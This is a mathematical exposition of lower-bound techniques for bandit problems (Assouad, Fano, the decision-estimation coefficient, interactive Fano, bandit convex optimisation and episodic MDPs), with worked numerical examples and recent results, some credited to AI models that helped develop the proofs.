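As with K arms, a pair of instances fixed in advance gives a bound of order √T at best, however large d is. The adversary can do better by choosing the second vector after studying the algorithm, as in the least-pulled-arm proof. Let the first vector be zero, which makes all actions equally good, and let the second have coordinates ±Δ with a sign pattern s. A round with action a adds ½Δ²⟨a, s⟩² to the divergence. Averaged over all 2^d sign patterns, ⟨a, s⟩² equals a_1² + … + a_d², which is at most d. So for every algorithm, the total divergence is at most ½Δ²dT for some pattern. Setting Δ = 1/√(dT) makes this bound ½, so the learner can't reliably detect the change. Its actions match the pattern only slightly better than chance, while the best action has expected reward dΔ per round. The regret is therefore of order dΔT = √(dT), which is 447 in the example, ignoring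 constants.

The true regret rate is d√T, which is 2,000 for d = 20 and T = 10,000. A lower bound of that order needs coordinates of θ as large as 1/√T. But at that size, a learner that plays random vectors of 1s and −1s collects a divergence of d/2 = 10 between the zero vector and each sign pattern, and the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality then guarantees a total error of at least only 0.00002. Two patterns that differ in a single sign are much harder to tell apart, but confusing them adds at most 2√T = 200 to the regret. The learner can easily detect that θ isn't zero but can't find all 20 signs, and no single pair of instances captures this difficulty.

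### Assouad's method

Assouad's method, from 1983, makes one simple comparison for each coordinate and adds up the losses. The hard family consists of all 2^d vectors whose coordinates are each ±1/√T.

1. The regret is a sum over coordinates. In each round, coordinate i adds (1 − a_i · sign θ_i)/√T, which is at least 1/√T if a_i has the wrong sign. A value of zero counts as wrong.
2. Let p_i(θ) be the probability that a_i has the wrong sign in at least half the rounds when the unknown vector is θ.
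3. Let θ′ be the same vector with the sign of coordinate i flipped. The mean rewards of action a under θ and θ′ differ by 2a_i/√T, so a round adds ½(2a_i/√T)² = 2a_i²/T to the divergence. Over T rounds, the divergence is at most 2, whatever the algorithm does.
4. If a_i has the wrong sign for θ in fewer than half the rounds, it has the wrong sign for θ′ in more than half. By the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, p_i(θ) + p_i(θ′) is therefore at least ½e⁻².
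5. Flipping coordinate i divides the whole family into such pairs, so p_i averages at least ¼e⁻² over the family. Adding up the coordinates shows that p_1(θ) + … + p_d(θ) is at least d/(4e²) for some θ.
6. A coordinate with the wrong sign in half the rounds costs at least (T/2) · (1/√T) = √T/2. For that θ, the regret is therefore at least d√T/(8e²).

In the example, this lower bound is only 34, but better constants raise it to 500. If the coordinates are ±1/(2√T), flipping the sign of one gives a divergence of at most ½ and, by Pinsker's inequality, a total variation of at most ½. The regrets from coordinate i under θ and θ′ sum to √T for every history, so their expected values sum to at least √T/2. This gives a lower bound of d√T/4.

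Each comparison assumes the learner knows all the other coordinates, which makes the problem easier. The rate is still right, because algorithms such as LinUCB, which pulls the action with the highest optimistic estimate, attain d√T up to logarithmic factors.

Chen and colleagues give the general form. Suppose the loss is a sum of d parts, one for each sign in a pattern, and for every decision, the values of part j before and after flipping sign j add up to at least 2Δ. The worst-case loss is then at least (dΔ/2)(1 − TV), where TV is the largest total variation distance between two instances that differ in one sign.

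### The shape of the action set

The rate d√T doesn't hold for every set of actions. A K-armed bandit is a linear bandit with d = K in which each action is a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Its minimax regret is of order √(dT), because the best action's reward depends on only one coordinate.

Many problems lie between these two cases. Suppose only p of the d coordinates of θ are nonzero. The adversary can divide the coordinates into p blocks of d/p and hide one good coordinate in each. The learner in effect plays p bandits at once, with d/p arms each, and sees only the sum of their rewards. If each block has at least two coordinates and T is at least pd, applying Assouad's argument to blocks instead of single coordinates gives a lower bound of √(pdT)/8. In the example, this bound is 56 for p = 1 and 177 for p = 10.

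The unit ball, where a_1² + … + a_d² is at most 1, needs a more careful proof. Putting more weight on one coordinate leaves less for the others, so the coordinates can't be treated separately. The proof follows coordinate i only until the values of a_i² add up to T/d, an equal share of the total. Until then, the learner has too little information about the sign of θ_i, and the regret from these rounds is enough for a bound of order d√T. *On the Minimax Regret for Linear Bandits* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2023) applies this proof to sets where |a_1|^p + … + |a_d|^p is bounded and states the result for every p > 1. However, the proof establishes it only for p ≥ 2, because the paper's bound on a_1² + … + a_d² fails for p < 2 when an action puts all its weight on one coordinate. For ellipsoids, *Linear Bandits on Ellipsoids* (Zhang, Hadiji and Combes, 2025) proves a lower bound of order dσ√T over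 long horizons, where σ is the noise level, and gives the first minimax optimal algorithm.

On the unit ball, an adversary that picks a new θ in every round forces less regret than one that keeps θ fixed and adds noise. Algorithms for the changing θ have regret of order √(dT), up to logarithms, while the lower bound for a fixed θ with noise is of order d√T. A lower bound for random rewards also holds against an adversary that could have chosen those rewards itself, but here the adversary may choose only rewards that are linear in the action a. Noise that is equally large for every action isn't linear on the ball. If every action has one more coordinate that always equals 1, the adversary can put the noise there, and the d√T bound applies again.

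### Fano's inequality

Assouad's method needs a loss that splits into coordinates. Fano's inequality works without this structure. Draw θ at random from m instances, and suppose that no decision is good for two of them, so that its losses on any two instances add up to at least 2Δ. The mutual information I between θ and the data is the average KL divergence between the distribution of the data given θ and their overall distribution. Then

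average loss ≥ Δ · (1 − (I + ln 2)/ln m).

The proof compares the real experiment with one in which the data are independent of θ. In the second experiment, the learner's decision has a loss below Δ with probability at most 1/m. The divergence between the two experiments is I. If s is the probability of a loss below Δ in the real experiment, the data-processing inequality gives kl(s, 1/m) ≤ I. Since kl(s, 1/m) is at least s · ln m − ln 2, s is at most (I + ln 2)/ln m.

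For example, suppose a learner chooses among a million experts and sees all their rewards in every round. One expert, drawn at random, has mean ε, and the others have mean 0, with Gaussian noise of variance 1. The mutual information I is at most the average divergence of the instances from any fixed distribution. Using the instance with no good expert as that distribution gives I ≤ ε²T/2. Since the natural logarithm of a million is 13.8, an adversary that sets ε²T/2 to 6.2 makes the learner follow a wrong expert with probability at least ½ in every round. The regret is then at least 1.76√T, or 176 for 10,000 rounds. Comparing only two instances would miss the factor √(ln N), where N is the number of experts. Assouad's method doesn't suit this loss, because the learner either follows the good expert or it doesn't.

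Fano's inequality is harder to use when the learner chooses its own data. In the linear bandit with coordinates ±1/√T, a learner that already knew θ would play the best action, and each round would add ½ · (20 · 0.01)² = 0.02 to the divergence from the zero vector. Over all T rounds, this gives I ≤ 200, which is useless because the logarithm of the number of instances is only 13.9. A proof has to use the fact that the learner doesn't know θ at the start. If the coordinates are Gaussian with variance v/T, then I is at most (d/2) · ln(1 + v) for every algorithm, or 6.9 in the example with v = 1. The chance that any fixed action is nearly optimal shrinks exponentially in d, so for small v the inequality gives the d√T rate. Chen and colleagues obtain this rate for the unit ball with a similar information bound from *Statistical Complexity and Optimal Algorithms for Non-linear Ridge Bandits* (2023),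 which studies bandits whose reward is a nonlinear function of ⟨a, θ⟩.

Assouad's method is therefore usually easier for bandits whose regret is a sum over coordinates, since each step needs only the divergence between two instances. Fano's inequality is better when the learner must find one answer among many. It can also show that the learner fails with probability close to 1, whereas Assouad's method bounds the average number of mistakes. With only two instances, the simplified form of Fano's inequality above gives only a trivial bound, and Le Cam's two-point bound is the appropriate choice.

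### The decision-estimation coefficient

Each of these proofs needs a hard family designed for its problem. Foster and co-authors looked for a single quantity that would give a lower bound for any interactive problem, and introduced the decision-estimation coefficient (DEC) in *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021). In their framework, a model M specifies the distribution M(π) of the observation, including the reward, for every decision π. The learner knows a class of models that contains the true one. Let L(M, π) be the best mean reward under M minus the mean reward of π under M.

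The definition starts from a reference model R. In the version used in the sharpest lower bounds, the coefficient at radius r is

dec(r) = min over p of max over M of E_p[L(M, π)], where M must satisfy E_p[H²(M(π), R(π))] ≤ r².

Here p is a distribution over decisions, E_p is the average over decisions drawn from p, and H is the Hellinger distance. The learner picks p, and the adversary then picks the model on which p loses the most, among those that p can barely distinguish from R. The coefficient of the class is the largest value of this game over all references R, which may be mixtures of models. The 2021 version replaces the constraint with a penalty, subtracting γ · H² from the loss for a chosen γ.

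The lower-bound proof uses a distribution p, the average fraction of rounds in which the algorithm makes each decision when run on the reference model. The adversary then picks the worst alternative model for that p, with r² of order 1/T. For K arms, p is the share of pulls that each arm receives, and the adversary raises the mean reward of an arm with a small share. Because the alternative depends on the algorithm, the two models need not satisfy any separation condition fixed in advance.

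It remains to show that the algorithm behaves similarly under the new model. The squared Hellinger distance between two histories does not decompose exactly by arm, but Chen and colleagues bound it by seven times the expected sum, under the reference model, of the single-round squared distances. If r² is of order 1/T, this sum stays bounded, and the regret is at least of order T · dec(r) under mild conditions on the class.

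The coefficient also leads to an algorithm, Estimation-to-Decisions. In every round, it estimates the model from past data, substitutes the estimate for R, and draws its decision from the minimising p. In *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, Foster and Rakhlin (2023) build a general theory in which the coefficient both limits how well any algorithm can perform and determines how to explore. They describe the resulting upper bounds as optimal up to estimation error.

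This can weaken the bound considerably. For the linear bandit with a zero reference, let p be uniform over vectors of 1s and −1s. For small θ, the average squared Hellinger distance is about a quarter of θ_1² + … + θ_d², so the constraint keeps the length of θ below about 2r. The loss |θ_1| + … + |θ_d| is then at most about 2r√d. With r = 1/√T, the regret bound can't exceed the order of √(dT), the same rate as in the earlier argument with two instances.

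The coefficient implies that a learner needs at least d/ε² rounds to bring its average loss per round down to ε, but the true number is of order d²/ε². For d = 20 and ε = 0.1, these are 2,000 and 40,000 rounds, ignoring constants. In general, the upper bound exceeds the lower bound by a factor that measures how hard it is to estimate the model. For a finite class, this factor is at most the logarithm of the number of models. *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (2023) removed other weaknesses in the 2021 bounds, such as a restriction to models close to the reference, but not this factor. The ridge-bandit paper attributes the gap to the proof, which still compares only two models.

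### When the adversary changes the model

*On the Complexity of Adversarial Decision Making* (Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues, 2022) lets an adversary choose a new model from the class in every round. The same coefficient, computed for the class enlarged to include all mixtures of its models, then determines whether the learner can achieve regret that grows more slowly than T. Mixtures matter because the adversary can draw each round's model independently from a fixed distribution. The learner's data then have the same distribution as data from the mixture, even if the mixture isn't in the original class.

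Suppose one of 1,000 arms always pays 1 and the others pay 0. Two more arms pay nothing, but each displays a number. One shows a secret key between 1 and 1,000, and the other shows the number of the good arm plus the key, wrapped around at 1,000. If the key is fixed, the learner can find the good arm in two pulls by subtracting. If an adversary redraws the key every round, both displays are uniformly random and carry no information about the good arm, so the learner has to try about 500 arms on average.

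Including mixtures makes no difference for K-armed bandits, linear bandits and bandits with convex rewards, because those classes already contain their mixtures. This fits the earlier result that an adversary can't raise the minimax rate for K arms by changing the rewards over time. But in problems where actions move the learner between states, mixing can make the coefficient exponentially larger. Foster and colleagues prove their lower bound only for algorithms whose regret is rarely far above its usual level.

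### Ghost data

Chen and colleagues combine the older methods with the DEC in their interactive Fano method. It starts with an algorithm, a distribution μ over models and a loss level Δ. The prover then chooses any reference distribution Q over histories. Data drawn from Q are "ghost data", because they don't depend on which model is true. Let ρ be the probability of succeeding by luck, meaning that a model drawn from μ and an independent history drawn from Q give a loss below Δ.

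Let s be the probability of a loss below Δ when the algorithm interacts with the true model. By the data-processing inequality, the divergence between two coins with success probabilities s and ρ is at most the average divergence between the real histories and Q. If that average is too small for s to reach 1 − δ, the loss is at least Δ with probability at least δ. The proof works for every f-divergence, including KL divergence, total variation and Hellinger distance.

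The classical Fano inequality applies only when no decision is good for two models. The new method only requires success on ghost data to be unlikely, and the probability of success may depend on the algorithm. Different choices of μ and Q recover the older methods.

| Method | Models drawn from μ | Source of the ghost data | Divergence | Success on ghost data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le Cam | two | average of the two | total variation | at most ½ |
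| Assouad, for each coordinate | two mixtures, one for each sign | average of the two | total variation | at most ½ |
| Fano | m separated models | average of all m | KL | at most 1/m |
| DEC | one, chosen to suit the algorithm | the algorithm's run on the reference model | Hellinger | depends on the algorithm |

A 10-armed bandit shows how the method works. One arm, drawn at random, has mean ε and the others have mean 0, all with Gaussian noise of variance 1. The ghost data come from the reference instance, in which every mean is 0. The learner succeeds if it pulls the good arm in more than half of the T rounds. At most one arm can be pulled that often, so the probability of success on ghost data is at most 0.1. The KL divergence, with the expectation taken under the reference, is ε²T/20 when averaged over the choice of good arm. The learner can succeed with probability above ½ only if this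 average exceeds kl(0.1, 0.5), which is about 0.37. For T = 10,000, the adversary can therefore set ε to 0.027 and make the learner fail with probability at least ½. A learner that fails pulls other arms in at least half the rounds and loses ε on average each time, so its regret is at least about 135.

### How many blind guesses would it take?

Chen and colleagues use the method to define the fractional covering number,

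N(Δ) = min over p of max over M of 1/p(decisions with L(M, π) ≤ Δ).

N(Δ) is the expected number of blind guesses needed to hit a decision within Δ of the best, when the learner chooses the best guessing distribution and the adversary chooses the worst model. With K arms, N(Δ) is at most K. For the linear bandit, suppose the 20 coordinates of θ are ±1/40 and the learner may play only vectors of 1s and −1s. Each wrong sign lowers the expected reward by 0.05, so a decision within 0.1 of the best has at most two wrong signs. Of the 2^20 possible decisions, 211 qualify, so N(0.1) is 2^20/211, or about 5,000.

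If the mean rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the noise is Gaussian with variance 1, a learner that plays fewer than ln N(2Δ) − 2 rounds misses the target accuracy Δ with probability at least ½ on some model. In the other direction, a learner can draw about N(Δ) decisions from the best guessing distribution and run an ordinary bandit algorithm on them. Without constants and logarithms, the number of rounds needed therefore lies between

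ln N(2Δ) and N(Δ/2)/Δ².

The upper bound is exponentially larger than the lower bound. No formula that uses only the covering number can close this gap, because K-armed bandits need a number of rounds close to the upper bound, while linear bandits need a number much closer to the lower bound.

Even so, the two bounds settle which bandit problems are learnable. With Gaussian noise, a learner can reach every accuracy in a finite number of rounds exactly when N(Δ) is finite for every Δ > 0. N(Δ) is infinite, for example, if one of infinitely many arms is good and pulling the others gives no information about it. Hanneke and Yang showed in 2023 that the corresponding question for noiseless rewards sometimes has no answer in standard set theory. The two results are consistent because their argument depends on the absence of noise.

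Combining the covering number with the DEC narrows the gap. Let D be the number of rounds that the DEC requires. If the class contains all its mixtures and satisfies mild regularity conditions, the number of rounds actually needed lies between max(D, ln N) and D · ln N, up to constants, logarithms and small changes in Δ. The upper bound is therefore at most quadratic in the lower bound, up to the same factors. For concave rewards in d dimensions, ln N is roughly proportional to d, whereas the estimation factor in the earlier upper bound could be exponential in d.

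For the linear bandit, D is of order d/ε² and ln N is of order d. Their product gives the correct d²/ε², but the general lower bound uses only the larger of the two, d/ε², so it misses a factor of d. Assouad's method or a direct bound on mutual information recovers that factor. Without the assumption about mixtures, the gap can be larger. In 2023, Chen and co-authors constructed a class of problems with hidden states for which no polynomial in D and the logarithm of the number of decisions bounds the number of rounds.

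### Bounds on bad runs

The interactive Fano method bounds the probability of a large loss as well as the average loss. Bongole, Zamani and colleagues develop this into a theory of minimax quantiles in *Risk Level Dependent Minimax Quantile Lower Bounds for Interactive Statistical Decision Making* (2025). The minimax quantile at level δ is the smallest value such that some algorithm can keep its loss at or below it with probability at least 1 − δ on every instance.

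Both Fano's and Le Cam's methods can be adapted to give lower bounds on the minimax quantile. The two-instance version requires the losses on the two instances to add up to at least 2Δ for every history. If the KL divergence is also below ln(1/(4δ(1 − δ))), the sharper form of the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality puts the total error above 2δ. The learner then fails with probability above δ on at least one of the instances, so the minimax quantile is at least Δ.

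For two arms with Gaussian rewards of variance 1, the adversary swaps means that differ by a gap g. The regrets on the two instances add up to gT, and the divergence is g²T/2. Choosing the largest permitted gap gives a quantile of at least

√((T/2) · ln(1/(4δ(1 − δ)))).

Over 10,000 rounds, this bound is 71 for δ = 0.1, 127 for δ = 0.01 and 249 for δ = 0.000001. Earlier bandit proofs gave the same dependence on T and δ, but Bongole and colleagues derive it from a theorem for general interactive problems. Multiplying a quantile bound by δ also gives a weak lower bound on the worst-case expected loss. In this example, that lower bound is at most about 9.5 for any δ, while comparing the same two instances directly gives 25.

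*Minimax Quantile Lower Bounds for Interactive Statistical Decision Making with Privacy* (Bongole, Zamani and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to K arms, where the quantile grows like √(KT log(1/δ)), and to learners that see only privatised data. A hospital, for example, might add Gaussian noise to test results before releasing them. If the original data have variance 1 and the added noise has variance σ², the divergence between two instances shrinks by a factor of 1 + σ². The adversary can then widen the gap between two arms by a factor of √(1 + σ²) without making it easier to detect, and the lower bound on regret grows by the same factor. For δ = 0.01, noise of variance 3 doubles the bound from 127 to 254.

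## How hard is bandit convex optimisation?

In a linear bandit, the loss has the same slope everywhere, so what the learner finds out about the slope in one place holds everywhere else. In bandit convex optimisation, the slope can vary from point to point, but the loss must be convex. A continuous function is convex if its value halfway between two points never exceeds the average of its values at those points. In each of T rounds, an adversary picks a convex loss function on a bounded convex set of points with d coordinates. The learner picks a point and sees only the loss there, possibly with noise. An engineer who adjusts d settings of a machine and can measure only the cost of each trial run faces this problem if the cost is a convex function of the settings. In the stochastic version, the loss function stays the same and only the noise changes between rounds.

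### Are linear losses the worst case?

Linear functions are convex, so the d√T lower bound for linear bandits on the unit ball also applies to bandit convex optimisation. It holds even when the learner observes losses exactly, since the adversary can create noise by adding a random constant to each round's loss.

For a learner that also sees the gradient of the loss, linear losses really are the hardest. A convex function f lies above its tangents, so for any point a and minimiser a*,

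f(a) − f(a*) ≤ ⟨∇f(a), a − a*⟩.

The regret on f therefore never exceeds the regret on the linear functions given by its tangents at the points played. But a bandit learner doesn't see the tangents. To estimate a slope, it has to compare losses at different points, and the slope may change between them.

Bubeck, Lee and Eldan conjectured in 2017 that the minimax regret is of order d^(3/2)√T, up to logarithmic factors. At the time, their upper bound was of order d^9.5 · √T, and the best lower bound was still the one for linear losses. Rajaraman and Han proved the first larger lower bound in *The Price of Hidden Curvature* (July 2026). For T ≥ d^(10/3), they showed that the regret is at least of order d^(4/3)√T, even in the stochastic version, so convex losses are harder than linear ones. For T between d² and d^(10/3), it is at least of order √d · T^(3/4). Flaxman, Kalai and McMahan's 2005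 algorithm achieves this rate, so the rate for these shorter horizons is now settled.

### A minimum inside a hidden tube

The hard family uses actions with 2d coordinates, split into two halves x and y. (Doubling the dimension changes only constants.) The adversary draws a vector u with d coordinates and a d × d matrix W, all with independent Gaussian entries. The entries of u have variance 1/(16d) and those of W have variance 1/d. The construction allows a range of tube widths, and with the narrowest one the loss is

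f(x, y) = ε · S(‖Wx − 2y‖/(16ε), ½‖x‖² − ⟨x, u⟩), where S(s, t) = ln(e^s + e^t) − ln 2.

The function S is a smooth version of the maximum, so the larger of its two arguments mostly determines the loss. The first argument is small only in a narrow tube around the points where y = Wx/2. The second is a quadratic with its minimum at x = u. The loss is therefore minimised at x = u and y = Wu/2, and any action whose first half is far from u loses at least order ε.

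To find u, the learner must observe the bowl, but outside the tube the first argument hides it. Suppose ε = 0.01 and the learner plays an x of length 0.8. If it knows Wx, it can choose y in the centre of the tube, where a small change in the bowl changes the loss by 58% of that amount, ignoring the factor ε. If it knows nothing about W and plays y = 0, the share falls to about 0.9%. Information grows with the square of this share, so playing y = 0 provides about 4,000 times less information about u.

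The learner can also shorten x, since short actions are close to the tube for every W. With a length of 0.16 and y = 0, the share is 27%. But shortening x weakens the signal ⟨x, u⟩, and the action still provides about 110 times less information than the first one.

### Why learning u requires learning W

If the learner knew W, it could find u in about d²/ε² rounds, as in a linear bandit. The proof shows that finding u takes many more rounds when W is unknown. It measures the learner's knowledge with Fisher information, which is the expected squared derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to an unknown parameter. For a small change in that parameter, the KL divergence is about half the Fisher information times the square of the change.

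1. Each coordinate of u has a prior variance of order 1/d. To locate u to within a small constant distance, the learner needs information of order d in at least half of the d directions, or order d² in total. A single round provides at most ε².
2. A round adds at most 1/256 to the total information about the entries of W. On the same scale, the Gaussian prior counts for d³, so the learner needs order d³ rounds to improve substantially on the prior for the whole matrix.
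3. Suppose that the learner's remaining uncertainty about Wx has size E. However it chooses y, the chance of landing in the tube is at most of order (ε/E)². The reason is a Sobolev inequality, by which a distribution with little Fisher information can't put much probability into a small ball.

Together, these steps limit the information about u after T rounds to order ε⁴T · (1 + T/d³). This must reach order d², so the learner needs at least order

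min(d^(5/2)/ε², d²/ε⁴)

rounds to find an action within a small multiple of ε of the best. For small ε, this is √d times as many as in a linear bandit.

A surprising observation can leave the learner less certain about W, so the proof tracks only the directions in which the learner has not yet gained much information. It permanently drops a direction once the learner has gained much information there.

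A learner with a low average loss could output the average of its actions, whose loss is no higher by convexity. The bound on the number of rounds therefore implies a regret of at least order d^(5/4)√T. Rajaraman and Han raise the exponent of d to 4/3 by accounting for the regret incurred in learning W. Actions that reveal W lie away from the centre of the tube, and their loss grows with the distance. The regret R therefore limits the information about W, and (R/d³)² replaces T/d³ in the bound above. If R were well below εT, the learner would need at least order d^(8/3)/ε² rounds to find u. This exceeds T when ε is a small enough multiple of d^(4/3)/√T, so the regret is at least of order εT = d^(4/3)√T.

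### From Gaussian to bounded instances

The theorem concerns 1-Lipschitz losses, whose values at two points never differ by more than the distance between the points. Gaussian entries can be arbitrarily large, so a few of the random instances are too steep. Rajaraman and Han keep only the instances where u has length at most 3/8 and W stretches no vector by more than a factor of 4. These all satisfy the Lipschitz condition, and the probability of drawing an instance outside this set is exponentially small in d.

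Leaving out the steep instances doesn't affect how an algorithm behaves on the others. Its average regret over all Gaussian instances therefore exceeds its average over the bounded ones by at most the steep instances' contribution. For the narrowest tube, this contribution is at most of order T · e^(−cd), where c is a positive constant, and is negligible for large d. The lower bound thus holds on average over the bounded instances, and so for at least one of them.

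### How far the construction can go

Rajaraman and Han also give an algorithm whose regret on this family matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors for every permitted tube width, so proving a larger lower bound requires a different family.

The algorithm avoids estimating all of W precisely. It takes d perpendicular directions v and learns each Wv only well enough to stay near the tube. It then plays each action and its negative, and subtracts the value of e^(f/ε) at one from its value at the other. Both actions are the same distance from the tube, so the contribution of that distance cancels. The difference depends on ⟨v, u⟩, which gives one coordinate of u. Once the learner has an estimate of u, it needs only one more product, W times that estimate.

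More tubes don't seem to help. Two tubes with separate matrices but the same y would usually have no point in common near x = u, so no action there would have a low loss. If each tube has its own block of coordinates, the learner can find the tubes one at a time, so the search effort adds up instead of multiplying, while the dimension also grows. These arguments are heuristic and don't rule out a design that links the tubes more cleverly. Rajaraman and Han conjecture that the true rate for long horizons is d^(3/2)√T.

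GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, two OpenAI models, developed both the hard family and the proofs under the authors' guidance.

### The upper bound of November 2026

For some stochastic problems, an algorithm already achieved the conjectured rate. Lattimore and György (2023), in *A Second-Order Method for Stochastic Bandit Convex Optimisation*, proved a regret bound of order d^(3/2)√T + d³, up to logarithms, for a learner that may play any point in space and knows roughly how far away the minimiser can be. For adversarial losses, the best guarantee remained of order d^(5/2)√T until Bakhtiari, Jamieson and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Bandit Convex Optimization with d^(3/2)√n Regret* (where n is the horizon T), reduced it to d^(3/2)√T, up to logarithms. Their guarantee holds with high probability, even against an adaptive adversary.

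The algorithm draws each action from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ. Averaging the loss f over this distribution gives a smoothed loss. If all coordinates have variance σ², the gradient of the smoothed loss at μ is

E[f(X) · (X − μ)]/σ²,

where X is the random action. A single observed loss times (X − μ)/σ² is therefore an unbiased estimate of the gradient, and a similar formula estimates the curvature. The algorithm combines the two into a quadratic approximation of the loss and uses it to update the mean and covariance of the Gaussian.

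These approximations are reliable only near the current mean, so the algorithm confines the mean to a region that shrinks over time. The best point may eventually lie outside this region, so the algorithm restarts whenever it estimates that it has done clearly better than every point in the region. The proof shows that its regret since the last restart is then negative, so restarting does not increase the total regret.

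The following values leave out constants and logarithms, for d = 64 and T = 100 million.

| Result | Rate | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound from linear losses | d√T | 640,000 |
| Lower bound of Rajaraman and Han | d^(4/3)√T | 2,560,000 |
| Upper bound of Bakhtiari and colleagues | d^(3/2)√T | 5,120,000 |
| Upper bound from 2005 | √d · T^(3/4) | 8,000,000 |
| Previous best adversarial bound of order √T | d^(5/2)√T | 327,680,000 (more than T) |

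The new upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of d^(1/6), which is 2 for 64 dimensions and 10 for a million. The factors omitted from this comparison matter far more in practice, because the full guarantee includes the fifth power of 100 · ln(100dT/δ), where δ is the permitted probability of failure. Even if all its unspecified constants equalled 1, the guarantee for d = 64 would improve on the trivial bound T only after more than 10^47 rounds.

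Bakhtiari and colleagues developed their proof in discussions with GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, and drew on their own earlier work. They date the solution to 1 November 2026, when the model first judged the proof correct. In a concurrent manuscript, an author using the name mt0-svg reported the same rate for expected regret against an oblivious adversary. The two drafts first appeared on GitHub on 9 and 10 November.

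### Exact values instead of noisy ones

If the loss function never changes and the learner sees its exact values, the task is to find a point near the minimum with as few evaluations (queries) as possible. In 1996 Protasov gave a method that reaches any accuracy ε with order d² · log d · log(1/ε) queries. The best lower bound had been of order d, taken from the easier problem in which each query also returns a gradient. In July 2026 Kerger proved in *Closing the Oracle-Complexity Gap in Derivative-Free Convex Optimization* that any deterministic algorithm needs at least order d²/log d queries to come within 10⁻⁷/√d of the minimum. With gradients, order d queries are enough for an accuracy of order 1/√d.

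Without noise, a deterministic algorithm produces a single history for each function, so the KL divergence between the histories of two functions is either zero or infinite, and is not useful here. Kerger's proof instead constructs two functions whose minimisers are far apart but for which every query the algorithm makes returns the same answer.

Each function in the hard family is the maximum of m = d/2 linear functions,

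f(x, z) = max over i of (x_i/2 + ⟨w_i, z⟩),

where x and z are the two halves of the query point. The vectors w_1, …, w_m are unknown and have m² coordinates in total. For each of them, the adversary keeps the set of values that agree with all its answers so far.

The adversary answers each query with a value that one of the linear functions can attain while the others stay at or below it. This confines one unknown vector to a slice of its set, which has one dimension fewer, and each of the other sets loses at most a fraction 1/(4m) of its volume. Some answers remove no dimension, and none removes more than one of the m² dimensions, so the algorithm needs order m² queries to determine the function, apart from a logarithmic factor for the lost volume.

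After m²/(100 · ln(em)) queries, at least half the sets still have 96% of their dimensions and are wide in a common direction. Moving the vectors in these sets to opposite ends along that direction gives the two functions. The functions' minimisers are more than 1/600 apart, so any point the algorithm returns is too far from at least one of them. Because the constant is small, the explicit bound exceeds d only when d is more than about 3,400.

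This adversary chooses its answers during play, which is valid against a deterministic algorithm because it would have made the same queries if the final function had been fixed from the start. Against a randomised algorithm, the adversary has to choose a distribution over functions in advance. *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds for Randomized Algorithms in Exact Value Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) independently does this with the pointwise maximum of k random linear functions. A near-optimal point must line up with the sum of the k hidden vectors. If the vectors are scaled so that this sum has squared length of order kd, each exact function value moves the algorithm's best estimate of the sum by only order log k in expected squared length. Taking k of order min(d, 1/ε²) gives a lower bound of order kd/log k queries for accuracy ε.

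These theorems count queries and do not depend on noise, so they don't limit regret as the noisy bounds do. With exact values of a fixed function, a learner can use Protasov's method to come within 1/T of the minimum and then keep playing the point it found, so its regret grows only logarithmically in T. With noise, each halving of ε multiplies the required number of rounds by at least four. For d = 64 and ε = 1/8, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the noisy lower bound is about two million rounds and the exact-value bound is about 4,000 queries.

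Kerger credits GPT-5.6 Sol Pro with solving the problem. He asked the model for matching upper and lower bounds without naming the exponent, and listed results that would not count, such as bounds for rounded values. The model found a first proof, for an accuracy of order d⁻³, in 148 minutes. A second session of 230 minutes led to the version for accuracy 1/√d. The proof assistant Lean has checked the first version. The final version uses results from convex geometry that Lean's libraries don't yet contain.

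AI models produced the hard families of loss functions in Kerger's paper and in Rajaraman and Han's, and the two families have a similar design. A linear loss has only d unknown coefficients, but in both families the minimiser depends on order d² unknown numbers, and each observation reveals little about them. Both proofs rely on established inequalities from geometry and analysis, so the new parts are mainly the choice of functions and the method of tracking what the learner knows.

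### Computation per round

These lower bounds apply even to algorithms with unlimited computation, so they can't show whether a fast algorithm must have more regret than a slow one. For years, the best guarantees for the two differed. Lattimore proved in 2020 that the minimax regret is at most of order d^(5/2)√T, up to logarithms, but the proof didn't give an algorithm. In 2024, the best efficient algorithm still had a guarantee of order d^(7/2)√T.

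The algorithm of Bakhtiari and colleagues runs in polynomial time, but its rounds become slower as play continues because each one involves solving two minimisation problems over a region bounded by one ellipsoid for every round since the last restart. The 2017 conjecture also included a limit on computation per round, and it is still unknown whether the algorithm could keep only a few ellipsoids without increasing its regret.

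## What changes when actions move the learner between states?

In most of the problems so far, an action affects only the reward of the current round. In a Markov decision process (MDP), it also affects the learner's next state. A delivery robot that takes the wrong corridor loses a little time immediately and may also end up far from all its remaining stops.

### Episodes, kernels and occupancy measures

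An episodic MDP has S states and A actions, and the learner plays T episodes of H steps each. At each step, the learner sees its state s, picks an action a, receives a reward between 0 and 1, and moves to state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). These probabilities form the transition kernel and depend on the past only through the current state and action, which is the Markov property. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state at each step. Regret is the best fixed policy's total reward minus the learner's, so it can be as large as HT.

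Suppose that each state can occur at only one step of the episode, so that the states form H layers. The occupancy measure q(s, a) of a policy is then the probability that the policy visits state s and takes action a there during an episode. The policy's expected reward per episode is

sum over s and a of q(s, a) · r(s, a).

If an adversary adds a bonus b to the reward of one pair (s, a), the policy's value rises by b · q(s, a), where q is the policy's occupancy measure. The transition kernel restricts which occupancy measures are possible, because the probability of entering a state must equal the probability of leaving it.

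### A known tree is a bandit

Suppose the learner knows the transition kernel but not the rewards. Let the states form a tree in which each action leads deterministically to a different child. After a fixed number of moves, the learner reaches one of L leaves and picks a last action there. The reward for this action is 1 with probability ½ and 0 otherwise, except that one hidden leaf-action pair gives 1 with probability ½ + ε. All earlier rewards are 0.

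Choosing a leaf also fixes the path to it, so the learner has K = LA choices in each episode. The tree is the same in every instance, so the probabilities of all moves cancel in the likelihood ratio. Every episode ends in exactly one pair, so the counts of the K pairs add up to T, like the pull counts of a bandit. The earlier proof with a randomly drawn good arm therefore applies here too. With ε of order √(K/T) and T at least 2K, it gives an average regret of at least

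(1 − 1/K)² · √(KT)/(4√2).

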